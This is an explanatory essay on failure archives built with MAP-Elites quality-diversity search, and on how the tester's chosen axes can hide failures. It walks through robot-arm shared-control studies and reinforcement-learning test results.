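# Blind spots in failure archives whose axes encode the tester's hypotheses

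## How failure archives work and what their axes can hide

A failure archive is a sorted collection of the failures found while testing a system, such as a robot, a self-driving car, an image classifier or a language model. A search program runs the system through thousands of scenarios, usually in simulation, and files the worst runs in a grid. Each axis represents something the tester wanted to vary, such as the distance between two objects on a table or the amount of noise in a user's commands. Testers choose the axes before the search starts, mostly from dangers they already suspect.

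The tester chooses the axes before seeing the failures, so two failures with different causes can match on every axis. Both then fall in the same cell, and each cell holds only one run. Someone who later reads the archive sees a full grid that shows only one of the two causes.

### Why testers want many failures

The simplest automated search for failures is optimisation. The tester defines a score for how badly a run went, and a program looks for the scenario that maximises it. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) and *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) both point out that such methods tend to converge on a single failure, either the most extreme or the most likely one. One example is not enough for engineers to decide which kinds of failure deserve work or how risky it would be to release the system.

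The single worst failure may not be useful to find. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) tested a robot arm that helps a person who steers it with a joystick. The worst thing such a user can do is push the stick the wrong way the whole time, which a search finds easily but which is unlikely in real use. The researchers wanted to know how noisy the commands could get before the arm failed, or how far apart two objects had to be before the robot could tell which one the user meant. Answering such questions requires failures spread over a range of noise levels or distances.

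Hand-written tests have a different weakness, because they cover only the failures their designer anticipated. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) makes this point about models that grade the steps of a mathematical argument. Quality-diversity search is meant to avoid both problems. It keeps many good solutions that differ in chosen respects, instead of one best solution, and in testing "good" means a severe failure.

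### MAP-Elites step by step

The standard quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). Mouret and Clune introduced it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) to find things like fast robots of every height and weight, not to test for failures. The algorithm carries over to testing because it works with any definition of "high-performing".

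A scenario x is a list of numbers that determines a test run. The tester supplies two functions of x. The severity f(x) measures how badly the run went, and b(x) returns the descriptors, which are numbers or categories computed from the run that set its place in the archive. Each descriptor is an axis of the archive.

Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, gives an example in which a robot arm and a person steam vegetables together. The person should empty the boiling water out of the pot before the robot puts the pot back on the stove. In one scenario, the stove is far from the sink and the person forgets. The arm lifts the full pot, stretches towards the stove, reaches the limit of its motors and drops the pot. Here x contains the positions of the objects and the settings of the simulated person. Severity is high because the task failed.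 The run's coordinates in the archive are its values on two descriptors, how rationally the person behaved (low) and the distance from pot to stove (high).

Cutting each axis into intervals divides the archive into cells. Two runs belong to the same cell if their descriptors fall into the same interval on every axis. Each cell keeps only one run, called its elite.

1. Generate a batch of random scenarios, run them all and file them.
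2. Select an occupied cell at random and take its elite.
3. Mutate it, that is, copy the scenario with a small random change.
4. Run the new scenario.
5. Compute its severity f and its descriptors b.
6. Let it compete within the cell that b points to. If the cell is empty, the new run moves in. If not, the new run replaces the elite only when its severity is strictly higher, and the algorithm discards the loser.

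Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out. The elites are the result of the search and also the parents of new runs. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites and found that their lineages crossed long stretches of the map, so a run in one cell can be the ancestor of a much better one far away.

The whole procedure comes down to one rule. Let L be the evaluation log, the record of every run the search carried out, including those the archive did not keep. Then the elite of cell c is

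$$E(c) = \arg\max_{x \in L,\; b(x) = c} f(x)$$

where b(x) = c means that the descriptors of x fall in cell c. In words, a cell keeps the run with the largest f among all the runs that landed there.

The usual measure of success is coverage, the share of cells that hold at least one run. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines it this way. Mouret and Clune instead divided by the number of cells that can be filled, which matters when some combinations of descriptors cannot occur. In failure testing, a filled cell may contain a harmless run, so Shihab and Afrin count the cells the search visited separately from the cells where it found a failure.

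### What an unmeasured dimension does

The rule uses only f and b. Let u be any other property of a run, such as which part of the robot's software produced the error. If no axis records u, then u is an unmeasured dimension.

One is collapse, where failures with different causes land in the same cell and only one survives. Suppose runs x and y share a cell but have different values of u. The algorithm compares f(x) with f(y) and keeps the run with the larger value, even if the other run is the only example of its cause in the entire search.

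A new run replaces the stored run in its cell only if it is strictly worse, so in a tie the archive keeps the earlier run. Ties are not rare. Nikolaidis notes that scenarios in which the robot and the person run out of time all receive the same f. When every run in a cell is a time-out, the tester sees only the cause of the first one.

The other effect comes earlier and influences which scenarios are run. The archive accepts a new scenario if it fills an empty cell or is more severe than the cell's occupant, but not for having a new value of u. The search therefore finds new values of u only by accident or when u happens to change along with one of the axes. When an unfamiliar failure does turn up but is no more severe than the occupant of its cell, the algorithm discards it. A few more mutations might have made it severe, but the algorithm generates new scenarios only from elites.

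Mouret and Clune's own results illustrate this, although they do not present them that way. They evolved simulated creatures built from blocks of muscle, soft tissue and stiff "bone", scored them by how far they travelled, and used two axes: the share of bone and the share of the available space the body filled. Within one map, neighbouring creatures had similar designs. As the share of bone increased, the designs changed gradually from a fast two-legged walker resembling a rabbit to a slow one resembling a turtle. Another run of the same algorithm, on the same axes, produced a map with different design themes. Body plan was not an axis, so the body plans that emerged depended on the run. This observation is based on pictures from a preliminary experiment, but it is the kind of result the rule predicts.

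Selection can also reduce variety in an unmeasured dimension. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, compared the underlying parameters of elites from different cells. In one task, which used a simulated arm with twelve joints, the axes were the two coordinates of the arm's tip, and the score was higher when the joint angles were more nearly equal. As the search went on, elites in different cells came to resemble one another. The same happened with a mathematical test function, but not with a six-legged walking robot, whose elites seemed to split into several clusters. The average distance from each elite to its nearest neighbour fell in all three tasks, though it would probably fall somewhat in any archive that is filling up. These archives held good solutions, not failures, so the evidence for failure testing is indirect.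 The mechanism still applies, because competition for a high f favours whatever traits go with a high f, and the archive reliably keeps alternatives only if an axis separates them.

A difference that the axes don't encode can still survive in the archive. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) had a simulated robot find its way through a maze. They write that the archive cannot capture several routes to the same spot if the only descriptor is where the robot ends up. They then tested the finished archives in sixteen versions of the maze, each with a single route left open. Even the archives with the end-point descriptor nearly always contained a controller that got to the goal or very close to it. There were about 5,000 cells, so different routes could survive in different cells, and the robot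 had range sensors that may have let some controllers react to a blocked passage. Richer descriptors increased the share of stored controllers that succeeded, from roughly 2% with the end point alone to 3 to 4% with 25 or more points along the path.

Coverage did not reveal this. In a version of the algorithm that used the same number of cells throughout, the end-point descriptor recorded the least about the route but filled the most cells, 73%, compared with 46% for a five-point description of the path and 36% for a 500-point description. Vassiliades and colleagues chose not to use coverage in their comparison partly because it does not show whether an archive holds the right diversity for the task. *Motif Diversity in Human Liver ChIP-seq Data Using MAP-Elites* (2026) reported a similar result in a search for DNA patterns, where coverage was comparable under different descriptors but the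 contents of the archives differed considerably.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, an archive has ten cells and the system under test has four separate faults, A, B, C and D. Each fault can cause a failure in every cell, and the search finds all forty combinations. The archive keeps ten of them.

Suppose first that in every cell each fault is equally likely to produce the most severe run, independently of the other cells. Fault A loses a given cell with probability 0.75. It vanishes from the archive if it loses all ten, which happens with probability

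$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$$

or about 6%. The chance that at least one of the four faults is missing is larger, about 22%.

Now suppose that A is always slightly milder than B. Then A is certain to be missing from every cell, however small the gap. Coverage is 100% in both cases, even by the stricter measure that counts only cells holding a failure.

Real systems presumably lie in between. If A has a 5% chance of winning each of the ten cells, it is missing from the archive about 60% of the time. Assuming that cells are independent is also generous, because severity may depend mainly on the fault rather than the cell. In the extreme case, one fault wins all ten cells and the archive contains none of the others. A finer grid helps when faults are evenly matched, since with a hundred cells the chance of losing one is negligible, but it doesn't help with a fault that is always milder than another.

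Fault A is milder than B but may be just as important, because it may occur far more often in use or need a completely different repair. Fixing B and searching again could reveal A, but each layer of masked faults would require a new search. The example also favors the archive by assuming that the search found all forty combinations. A real search may well miss some if nothing pushes it to vary the cause.

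### Blindness that the axes do not produce

A failure can also be missing from an archive for reasons that have nothing to do with how the tester drew the grid.

A failure may be missing from an archive because the simulator cannot produce it. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks. They repeated the tests in pure simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and with virtual objects blended into real sensor data. Some failures did not carry over between set-ups. Pure simulation understated how much real runs vary because its physics was too idealized, and sensor data mattered more than how the car responded to commands. An archive built in pure simulation could not contain failures that depend on these effects,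 whatever its axes. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts at nine companies that develop automated driving for *In the Driver's Seat*, and mention hardware faults and delays as things that software simulation cannot expose. Using a second simulator is only a partial check, because two simulators can agree with each other and still differ from physical outcomes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) singles out this problem for further research.

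An archive may also miss a failure because the oracle, the rule that decides whether a run was a failure, does not count it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a leap-year function that returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. Tests of drones or cars often have no such simple fact to check against, and *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) describes the decision as immensely difficult in some cases. In a quality-diversity search the oracle is normally part of f, so a failure it misses gets a low severity and is unlikely to displace anything in the archive.

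Some of these exclusions are deliberate. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) searched for highway collisions between a tested car and a hostile one, and counted a collision only if the hostile car had kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. This rule is a sensible way to filter out crashes that no driver could have avoided, but it also excludes any fault that appears only after a dangerously close cut-in.

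Other exclusions are accidental. In 1,000 test drives with an existing tool, at least one oracle reported a failure in 169. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) audited those 169 cases by hand, found that 13 had the wrong combination of labels, and marked another 19 as uncertain. The audit covered only flagged drives, so it doesn't show how many of the other 831 contained real failures.

In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) planted defects in a customer-service agent built on a language model and treated its test suite as an archive. One defect, which made the agent hand customers over to a human whether or not that was right, revealed problems with both the oracle and the axes. When the tests were scored by the final state of the records, the defect lowered the pass rate by 7 percentage points in an airline setting and not at all in a retail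 one. When a language model scored the conversations, the drops were 22 and 20 points. An agent that does nothing passes the records check whenever the correct outcome is to leave the records alone. The suite also sorted its tests by requirement, type of customer and kind of scenario, with no descriptor for whether a conversation ended in a hand-over. Yadav advises matching the descriptors to the defects one wants to catch. The study is a pilot, with one version of most defects.

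Distinguishing the four kinds of blindness is useful because they leave different traces in the evaluation log and need different remedies. One remedy is re-indexing, which means computing new descriptors for completed runs and refiling the runs under them.

| Kind of blindness | Is the failure in the evaluation log? | What could bring it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse within a cell | Yes, with a high severity | Re-indexing under new descriptors |
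| No pressure to vary the dimension | Perhaps not, though the simulator could produce it | A new search with an axis for that dimension |
| Simulator cannot produce it | No | A better simulator, or physical tests |
| Oracle does not count it | Possibly, with a low severity | A new oracle, or people who read the runs |

A failure can be re-examined only if its log was saved. Humeniuk and colleagues record every failure they find, rather than keeping one per archive cell. They collected about 200 distinct failures for each of two driving controllers and then sorted them into about twelve patterns. The sorting relies on a fixed vocabulary of events such as cut-ins and braking, so two failures with the same events but different causes can end up in one pattern. Both failures remain in the record, however, and can still be examined.

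### Why testers start from known hazards all the same

Despite these problems, choosing axes based on a suspicion can help the search. Mouret and Clune listed the user's choice of dimensions first among their algorithm's benefits. In an earlier study, evolved soft creatures had rarely used bone, and the researchers had tried many settings to change that. With bone as an axis, the search looked for the best creature at every level of bone. Similarly, a tester who worries about wet roads can make wetness an axis, which pushes the search to try dry, damp and flooded roads and report the worst run it finds on each. Without that axis, the search might try only dry roads.

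Such maps are also easy to read. Fontaine and Nikolaidis could have used three axes at once but kept to two because two are easier to visualise and inspect. When the axes have familiar names, an engineer can see roughly where failures start. A map sometimes shows something nobody was looking for. In the soft-creature maps, a thin strip of high scores appeared where bodies filled about 7% of the space. These bodies were upright sheets one block thick, which scored well because of a quirk in the simulator. They stood out because the quirk happened to line up with an axis.

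Each added axis multiplies the number of cells. With ten intervals per axis, two axes give 100 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades and colleagues report that MAP-Elites had worked only with two to six dimensions. For a maze descriptor with 50 numbers, the grid would have needed 4,096 terabytes of memory before storing a single run. A large grid also weakens competition between runs, because few land in the same cell. With 24 axes, the best six-legged walker from the ordinary grid reached 0.16 metres per second, compared with 0.44 for a variant that spreads a fixed number of cells, here 10,000, over the space. But with many axes, Nikolaidis warns, the variant's cells become so large that new runs may all land in the same one, which would bring collapse back.

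So testers can use only a handful of axes and have to choose them. The companies that Song and colleagues interviewed draw their test scenarios from standards and regulations, expert knowledge, and recorded or synthetic data. Humeniuk and colleagues started from ISO 34502, a standard that lists 24 critical highway scenarios, and concentrated on four. It makes sense to use what people already know about how cars crash. The case for doing so weakens as systems become more complicated, because engineers then find it harder to predict the likely failures by hand, as *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) observes. Hand-made descriptors may also miss important relationships, according to *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025). *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) counts the need to define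 the space in advance among the algorithm's limitations and instead uses learned descriptors, which a model extracts from data.

Mouret and Clune acknowledged the related drawback that their algorithm cannot add types of cell that the original space did not contain, though a person can. Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend starting with a first set of axes, looking at the failures, choosing new axes based on them and testing again. How well this works depends on whether the first archive kept the failure that would reveal a missing axis.

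## A shared-control robot arm that failed for a reason no axis measured

In the experiment that Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran themselves, the first archive did keep such a failure. They posted the study in 2020 and revised it in 2021. The user shares control of a robot arm with software, and pushes a joystick to steer the arm towards one of two bottles on a table. The software estimates from the joystick movements which bottle the user wants, and the arm moves towards that bottle partly on its own.

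The software, a published program called hindsight optimization, had done well in an earlier trial with human participants, where three objects stood in a row facing the robot. Researchers who test their own algorithm may unconsciously lay out scenes that suit it, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis let each bottle stand anywhere in an area of 25 by 20 centimetres. The failure described below could not have occurred without this freedom, whichever axes the archive used.

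### Axes taken from expected causes

Nine numbers define a scenario with two bottles. Four are the bottles' coordinates, and the other five describe how the user steers. The user follows a straight line from the gripper to the wanted bottle, except that each number d_i shifts one of five evenly spaced points on the line sideways by up to 5 centimetres. The severity f is the time the arm takes to reach the wanted bottle, and the simulation stops after 10 seconds.

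The researchers defined three descriptors, each because they expected it to affect how well the software could guess the user's goal. One is the distance between the goals,

$$b_1 = \lVert g_H - g_N \rVert_2$$

where g_H is the position of the wanted bottle and g_N that of the nearest other one. Bottles that stand close together should be harder to tell apart. This axis runs from 0 to 32 centimetres in 25 intervals.

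Variation in the user's input measures how far the user strays from the straight line:

$$b_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i^2}$$

A perfect user has a value of 0, and the axis has 100 intervals.

The last descriptor, the user's rationality, comes from a standard model of people who choose good actions more often than bad ones. If the gripper is at x_R, the probability that the user commands the velocity u_H is

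$$P(u_H \mid x_R, g_H, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\left(\lVert u_H \rVert_2 + \lVert x_R + u_H - g_H \rVert_2\right)}$$

With a large β the user heads straight for the bottle, and with β = 0 all commands are equally likely. (The formula in the paper has a stray minus sign, but the text makes the meaning clear.) The descriptor is the β that best explains the user's commands over the whole run,

$$b_3 = \arg\max_{\beta} P(\beta \mid x_R^{0..T}, g_H, u_H^{0..T})$$

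on a scale from 0 to 1,000 with 101 intervals. Rationality and variation are two ways of measuring much the same suspicion, that sloppy steering misleads the robot.

Each archive had two axes. The researchers paired distance with rationality, then distance with variation, and repeated the second pairing with three bottles. They compared MAP-Elites with random search and with CMA-ES, an optimiser that concentrates on the most severe runs. They filed the runs of the other two methods in the same grids. Each method had five trials per archive, of 10,000 runs each. The average coverage was as follows.

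| Axes | MAP-Elites | Random search | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 62.8% | 22.3% | 24.8% |
| Distance and variation, two bottles | 63.0% | 48.4% | 38.9% |
| Distance and variation, three bottles | 57.4% | 41.9% | 34.5% |

These figures count every occupied cell, including those in which the arm succeeded. Random search covered the rationality axis poorly because a single stray point is enough to make a user look irrational, so most of its runs fell at the irrational end. MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid, including cells for nearly perfect users. An axis intended to show how much noise the robot could tolerate therefore also made the search try users with almost no noise.

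### A failure with a nearly perfect user

Much of the archive looked as expected. The arm finished quickly when the bottles were far apart and the user steered well. When the user steered badly, it sometimes went to the wrong bottle and stayed there until time ran out.

But the arm also timed out with users who steered almost perfectly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed elites from different regions of the archives to find out why and to check that the time-outs were not artefacts of the simulator. In one of these runs, the bottle the user wanted stood just behind the other one. The arm stopped at the front bottle on its way to the rear one, although the user kept steering towards the rear bottle.

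No axis recorded whether the bottles stood in line with the robot. Two bottles 10 centimetres apart have the same distance descriptor whether they stand side by side or one behind the other.

The replay showed where the arm stopped but not why, so the researchers read the program's public code. They found that two things together held the arm in place.

One was the cost function, the formula with which the software scores how far the arm still is from each goal. The cost is constant far from a bottle, but within a certain distance it switches to a smaller value that shrinks as the gripper gets closer. This can help a user line the gripper up with an object. But when a user steers perfectly toward the rear bottle, the gripper passes close to the front one, and the front bottle's cost suddenly drops far below the rear bottle's. Because the software assumes that users try to keep the cost low,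 it then rates the front bottle as the likely goal.

The other was the strength of the simulated user's pushes. The command sent to the arm is a sum,

$$u_R = u_R^A + u_R^u$$

where the first term is the robot's own movement towards the goal it considers likely and the second follows the joystick. The simulated user pushed in proportion to the distance from the next point on the path, so the push became weak as the gripper neared that point. The robot's own term then cancelled it out.

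The researchers tested both parts of this explanation. The arm reached the right bottle when they removed the shrinking term from the cost function. It also came free when they instead had the user push as hard as possible towards the right bottle, though the user had to "fight" the robot. A real person could therefore always reach the right bottle eventually, and the 10-second time-out partly reflects how the simulated user behaved. That behaviour had some basis in pilot studies, where people pushed hard to correct the robot and then eased off. The researchers also reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with human input.

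Removing the shrinking term also fixed the failure they had examined with a user who steered badly. The original suspicion was partly right, because noisy steering did bring the arm close to the wrong bottle, but the same cost function that caused the surprising failure kept it there. An alignment axis would have separated two kinds of scene even though both failures came from the same fault in the code.

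### Why the archive kept this failure

The archive kept the aligned bottles because they produced failures in cells where the researchers expected success. Suppose a cell covers bottles that are close together and a user who steers almost perfectly. If the bottles stand side by side, the arm presumably reaches the right one in a few seconds, so f is low. If one stands behind the other, the run times out and f is 10. The archive keeps the aligned run for that cell, and no other run can replace it because 10 is the maximum.

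When the user steers badly, a time-out caused by noise and one caused by alignment both score 10, and MAP-Elites keeps whichever came first. The search could therefore have found many aligned failures in this region without keeping any. If alignment had caused trouble only when the user also steered badly, the replays might have shown only noise misleading the arm, as the researchers expected.

So an axis based on a suspected cause can reveal an unsuspected one, but mainly at the end where testers expect no failures. That is a reason to extend axes well into the range that testers consider safe. A tester who had skipped the nearly perfect users as uninteresting might well have missed the problem.

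In a second experiment in the same study, Fontaine and Nikolaidis placed one bottle behind an obstacle and compared hindsight optimization with linear policy blending, an older method that takes a weighted average of the user's and the robot's commands. Theoretical work had predicted that blending could cause collisions near obstacles, so they added an axis for that kind of failure, with two values, collision and no collision. They ran 20,000 scenarios for each method.

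Severity was again the time until the run ended, now capped at 15 seconds, but a collision also ended the run. An early crash therefore scored as less severe than a slow success, and without the collision axis MAP-Elites would have discarded the crash whenever the two shared a cell. With that axis, the blending archive contained many collisions, some with nearly perfect users. The user steered round one side of the obstacle and the robot round the other, and the average of their commands led into it. Hindsight optimization produced few collisions, and the researchers traced those to occasional delays in the simulator.

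This experiment also came close to measuring alignment, because one of its axes was the sideways distance between the bottle and the obstacle, which is zero when the bottle is directly behind the obstacle. Hindsight optimization sometimes timed out in that position, with the arm switching between grasping and backing away. Here the time-outs showed up as bars in the plotted archive, so the pattern was visible before anyone replayed a run.

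### From an observed failure to a new axis

Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggested that generated scenarios could help researchers design real-world studies, whose findings could guide further testing. The clearest later case of a failure becoming an axis is in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023), which Fontaine and Nikolaidis co-wrote. But that paper took up a different part of the earlier finding, in a different task.

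In this task a person labels three packages while a robot arm stamps them. The two cannot work on the same package at once, so the robot estimates which package the person is heading for and goes to another. Since a wrong guess about the person's goal had caused one of the earlier failures, the researchers made wrong guesses an axis. The descriptor is the highest probability that the robot gives to any wrong package at any point in the run,

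$$b = \max_{t} \; \max_{g \neq g_H(t)} P_t(g)$$

where g_H(t) is the package the person is really heading for at time t and P_t(g) is the probability the robot gives to package g. A high value means that the robot was at some point confident and wrong.

They were most interested in the low end of this axis, where the robot guesses correctly and any failure must have another explanation. They found such a failure in a run with a descriptor of only 0.3. The robot never strongly favoured a wrong package, but the team was slow because the arm, moving in a straight line between two parts of the workspace, came close to its joint limits or to hitting itself and had to plan a new route. At the high end, a run with a value of 0.9 took 77 seconds, about average for the task, because the wrong guess had little effect on where the robot needed to go. A tester who assumed that wrong guesses were the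 main cause of delay would have misjudged both runs.

Bhatt and colleagues recreated these two scenarios and two others with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. This shows that the failures can happen outside the simulator if someone moves that way, but not how often people do.

The axis helped, but no axis measured how close the arm came to its joint limits. People again had to work out the cause from the run. The paper lists as a limitation that the system does not explain the behaviour it finds, and suggests combining it with methods for explaining robot failures.

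In another variant, Bhatt and colleagues kept the same axes but let the search control the simulated person's speed and rationality as well as the positions of the packages. The failures fell into broadly the same categories as before. They attribute this to the limits they had set to keep the person realistic, so the result is weak evidence about the axes.

When they returned to the arm with the joystick, they kept distance and variation as the axes and did not add alignment, but they changed the search. They trained a neural network to predict the outcome of a scenario, which let them try many scenarios with little computation and simulate only a selection. With the same budget of 10,000 simulated runs, their searches found failures in the corner of the archive with nearly perfect users and widely separated bottles, where MAP-Elites had found none. The paper doesn't give the cause, but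 these failures show that a region without failures on a map may reflect a weak search, even when the map's axes cover that region.

Nikolaidis's group seems to have repaired the original problem without adding a new axis. Nikolaidis writes that they used the failures to refine the robot's cost function and prevent it from failing. His 2024 review again describes the joystick task with distance and variation as the axes. The group's web page, ICAROS Lab's *Research Overview*, includes the abstract of a longer journal version from 2022, which adds a second quality-diversity algorithm. The abstract mentions no new axis, though it could easily have left one out.

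Neither Bhatt and colleagues nor Nikolaidis describes testing the joystick arm with an alignment axis, so neither follows a single system from a failure to a new axis to a new test. Fixing the known fault first is reasonable, though that fault may have hidden milder ones.

### How much a person can check

Human review worked in this case, but the researchers had to notice that failures with good steering made no sense, read the code, and then change it to test their explanation. Someone testing a closed product could take only the first step. Watching replays would not have been enough, because the arm ended up stuck at the wrong bottle in both failures, and a reviewer who labelled runs by what the arm did would have put them in the same category.

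Replaying also helps remove false alarms. Bhatt and colleagues found that some of their failures came from errors in their own set-up. The real arm could reach certain positions that the simulated arm couldn't, because the file describing the robot contained small mistakes.

Reviewing a whole archive is a bigger job, but it was still manageable for the joystick arm. The grid for distance and variation has 25 × 100 = 2,500 cells, so 63% coverage means about 1,575 elites. The study also reports the sum of f over all elites, a common measure of an archive's overall quality. Because f is a time in seconds, this sum is also the time needed to watch every elite at normal speed, which was 11,216 seconds, or a little over three hours. In the package task, where a run can last 100 seconds, the archive with the highest total would take more than 31 hours to watch, and few teams would do that after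 every software update.

So reviewers have to choose, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis did so sensibly by replaying elites from different regions and concentrating on the archives that MAP-Elites had filled best. They describe two failures in detail, one expected and one surprising. But reviewers who follow surprise can miss faults, because a failure in a region where failures are expected looks explained before anyone has watched it. If some of the runs with sloppy users had failed because of a separate fault, the map would have given reviewers no reason to look at them more closely.

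A random sample of failing cells would reduce this bias. If a fault accounts for a share p of the failures in the archive, the chance that n randomly chosen failing cells include at least one example is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a fault causes 5% of the failures, replaying 59 cells gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For the joystick arm, those replays take less than ten minutes, plus the time needed to understand them. A fault that causes 1% of the failures requires 299 cells for the same chance.

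This still covers only the runs kept in the archive. About 8,425 of the 10,000 runs in a trial are not in the final archive. That is a little over five for each filled cell, though they were surely spread unevenly. A reviewer could pick some cells in which the elite timed out and also replay the discarded runs that timed out in those cells. If a discarded run failed for a different reason from the elite, that is a case of collapse. Enough such pairs would give a rough estimate of how often collapse happens in that archive, which neither coverage nor a review of the elites can provide.

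Keeping the evaluation log would have taken almost no storage, because nine numbers specify a scenario. The simulation is meant to be deterministic, so anyone with the log could reproduce a discarded run, barring occasional delays in the simulator. The log would also contain the positions of both bottles. Once the researchers knew that alignment mattered, they could have calculated it for all 10,000 runs without new simulations and checked whether aligned bottles also caused time-outs among the sloppy users.

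Sampling would help less with the other effect of an unmeasured dimension, which is that nothing pushes the search to vary it. If the search had rarely placed one bottle behind the other, the log would have contained few aligned runs to sample. Reviewers must also be able to tell two causes apart, which for this arm meant reading the code.

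## A simulated lander and walker tested under different axes

Telling two causes apart by reading code takes time and access that many testers lack. An easier check is to measure how varied the failures are using a quantity that no axis records, then compare the result with the archive's coverage. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for three simulated agents, and the two measures gave opposite results for one of them.

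The agents had been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. In Bipedal Walker, it moves the joints of a two-legged robot to cross steps, pits and stumps. In Taxi, it picks up a passenger on a map of 18 by 13 squares and drives them to a destination.

The researchers used the agent's total reward in place of a severity score and kept the run with the lowest reward in each cell. They recorded separately whether a run failed, so a successful run could displace a failed one that had earned slightly more reward.

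The experiment compared MAP-Elites with random testing, Novelty Search and MDPFuzz. Each tool ran 5,000 tests per trial, and the results are medians over ten trials with different random seeds. MAP-Elites spent its first 1,000 tests on random scenarios. Novelty Search ignores severity and looks only for runs whose descriptors differ from those of earlier runs. MDPFuzz mutates scenarios and favours those that take the agent through unfamiliar sequences of situations. In a replication, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) reported that this preference does not lead to more faults. The runs from every tool went into the same kind of grid, with 50 × 50 = 2,500 cells.

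The number of distinct failures, compared with random testing, was as follows.

| Tool | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | up to 206% more | 30% more | up to 12% more |
| Novelty Search | up to 152% more | 56% more | 23% fewer |
| MDPFuzz | about the same | 17% more | 27% fewer |

### Varied landings with similar endings

The two axes for Lunar Lander were the craft's horizontal position and its vertical speed when it first touched the ground. The terrain was the same in every test, so a scenario consisted of only two numbers, the sideways and vertical force on the craft at the start.

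Judged by the archive, quality-diversity search did very well. MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing, and Novelty Search 138% more. (Counting all occupied cells, the gains were only 14% and up to 20%.)

Mazouni and colleagues also looked at how the runs ended. The state of the lander consists of eight numbers, which Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* lists as its two coordinates, its two velocities, its angle, its rate of turn and whether each leg touches the ground. The researchers took the last state of every failed run and calculated how far it was from the three most similar ones. The average over all n failed runs is

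$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \in N_3(i)} \mathrm{dist}(s_i, s_j)$$

where s_i is the final state of run i and N_3(i) contains its three nearest neighbours. A small D means that many failures ended in nearly the same way.

By this measure, the failures from quality-diversity search were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing. MDPFuzz filled far fewer cells with failures, but the final states of those failures were about 10% more spread out.

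Mazouni and colleagues attribute the mismatch to what happens after touchdown. A lander that comes down beside the pad still has to glide over to it, and its body can hit the terrain on the way. Quality-diversity search may have found landings at many positions that all ended in a collision with the same edge, while MDPFuzz may have found landings at similar positions that ended in collisions with slightly more edges.

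Nobody could have noticed this from the archive alone. Two landings in different places fill two cells even if they end at the same edge, so a single weakness can fill a large part of the map. This error is the opposite of collapse, and a finer grid would make it worse. Driving tests that judge a run at first contact have a similar gap, which mattered in the 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer it only as an interpretation and do not report replaying the runs. Part of the drop may also have a duller cause. The distance between neighbours shrinks when there are more points, even if they cover the same region. For n points spread over a region with d dimensions, roughly

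$$D \propto n^{-1/d}$$

MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing. Tripling n lowers D by 42% if the final states vary in two dimensions, by 31% if they vary in three and by 13% if they vary in eight. The paper describes no correction for this. A drop of 30% is therefore about what one would expect if MAP-Elites had found more failures in the same region, without any extra crowding at one edge. Comparing equally large random samples of failures from each tool would show whether crowding contributed to the drop.

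Even on this reading, the archive seems to overstate the variety of failures. It has almost three times as many failing cells, but there is no evidence of a wider range of endings in the final states.

The final state also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. One lander might reach an edge because it came in too fast, and another because it fired the wrong engine while gliding. The terrain never changed, so neither measure could capture failures that occur only on different terrain.

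In Taxi, the axes were the number of actions needed to pick up the passenger and the number needed to drop them off. No tool filled clearly more cells with failures than random testing. But the final states of MDPFuzz's failures were up to 50% more spread out, and the quality-diversity tools also showed large but unstable gains in spread. Counting filled cells therefore missed variety in the final states.

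### Four pairs of axes for the walker

In the walker experiment, Mazouni and colleagues changed the axes themselves. A scenario is a list of 15 obstacles, each flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump, and the robot fails if its body touches the ground. They took their descriptors from a set that Gupta, Aubert-Kato and Cazenille had designed by hand for the same robot. These are averages over the whole run and include distance to the goal, body tilt, force on the joints, hip angle and speed, and how often both feet leave the ground. The main experiment paired distance with tilt, and they then repeated it with three other pairs.

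MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing, depending on the pair of axes. Novelty Search varied much more, finding about 90% more failures than random testing with one pair and about 20% fewer with another. The researchers attribute the difference to how the tools choose what to mutate. MAP-Elites builds on runs with low rewards, which helps whatever the axes are, while Novelty Search relies only on the descriptors.

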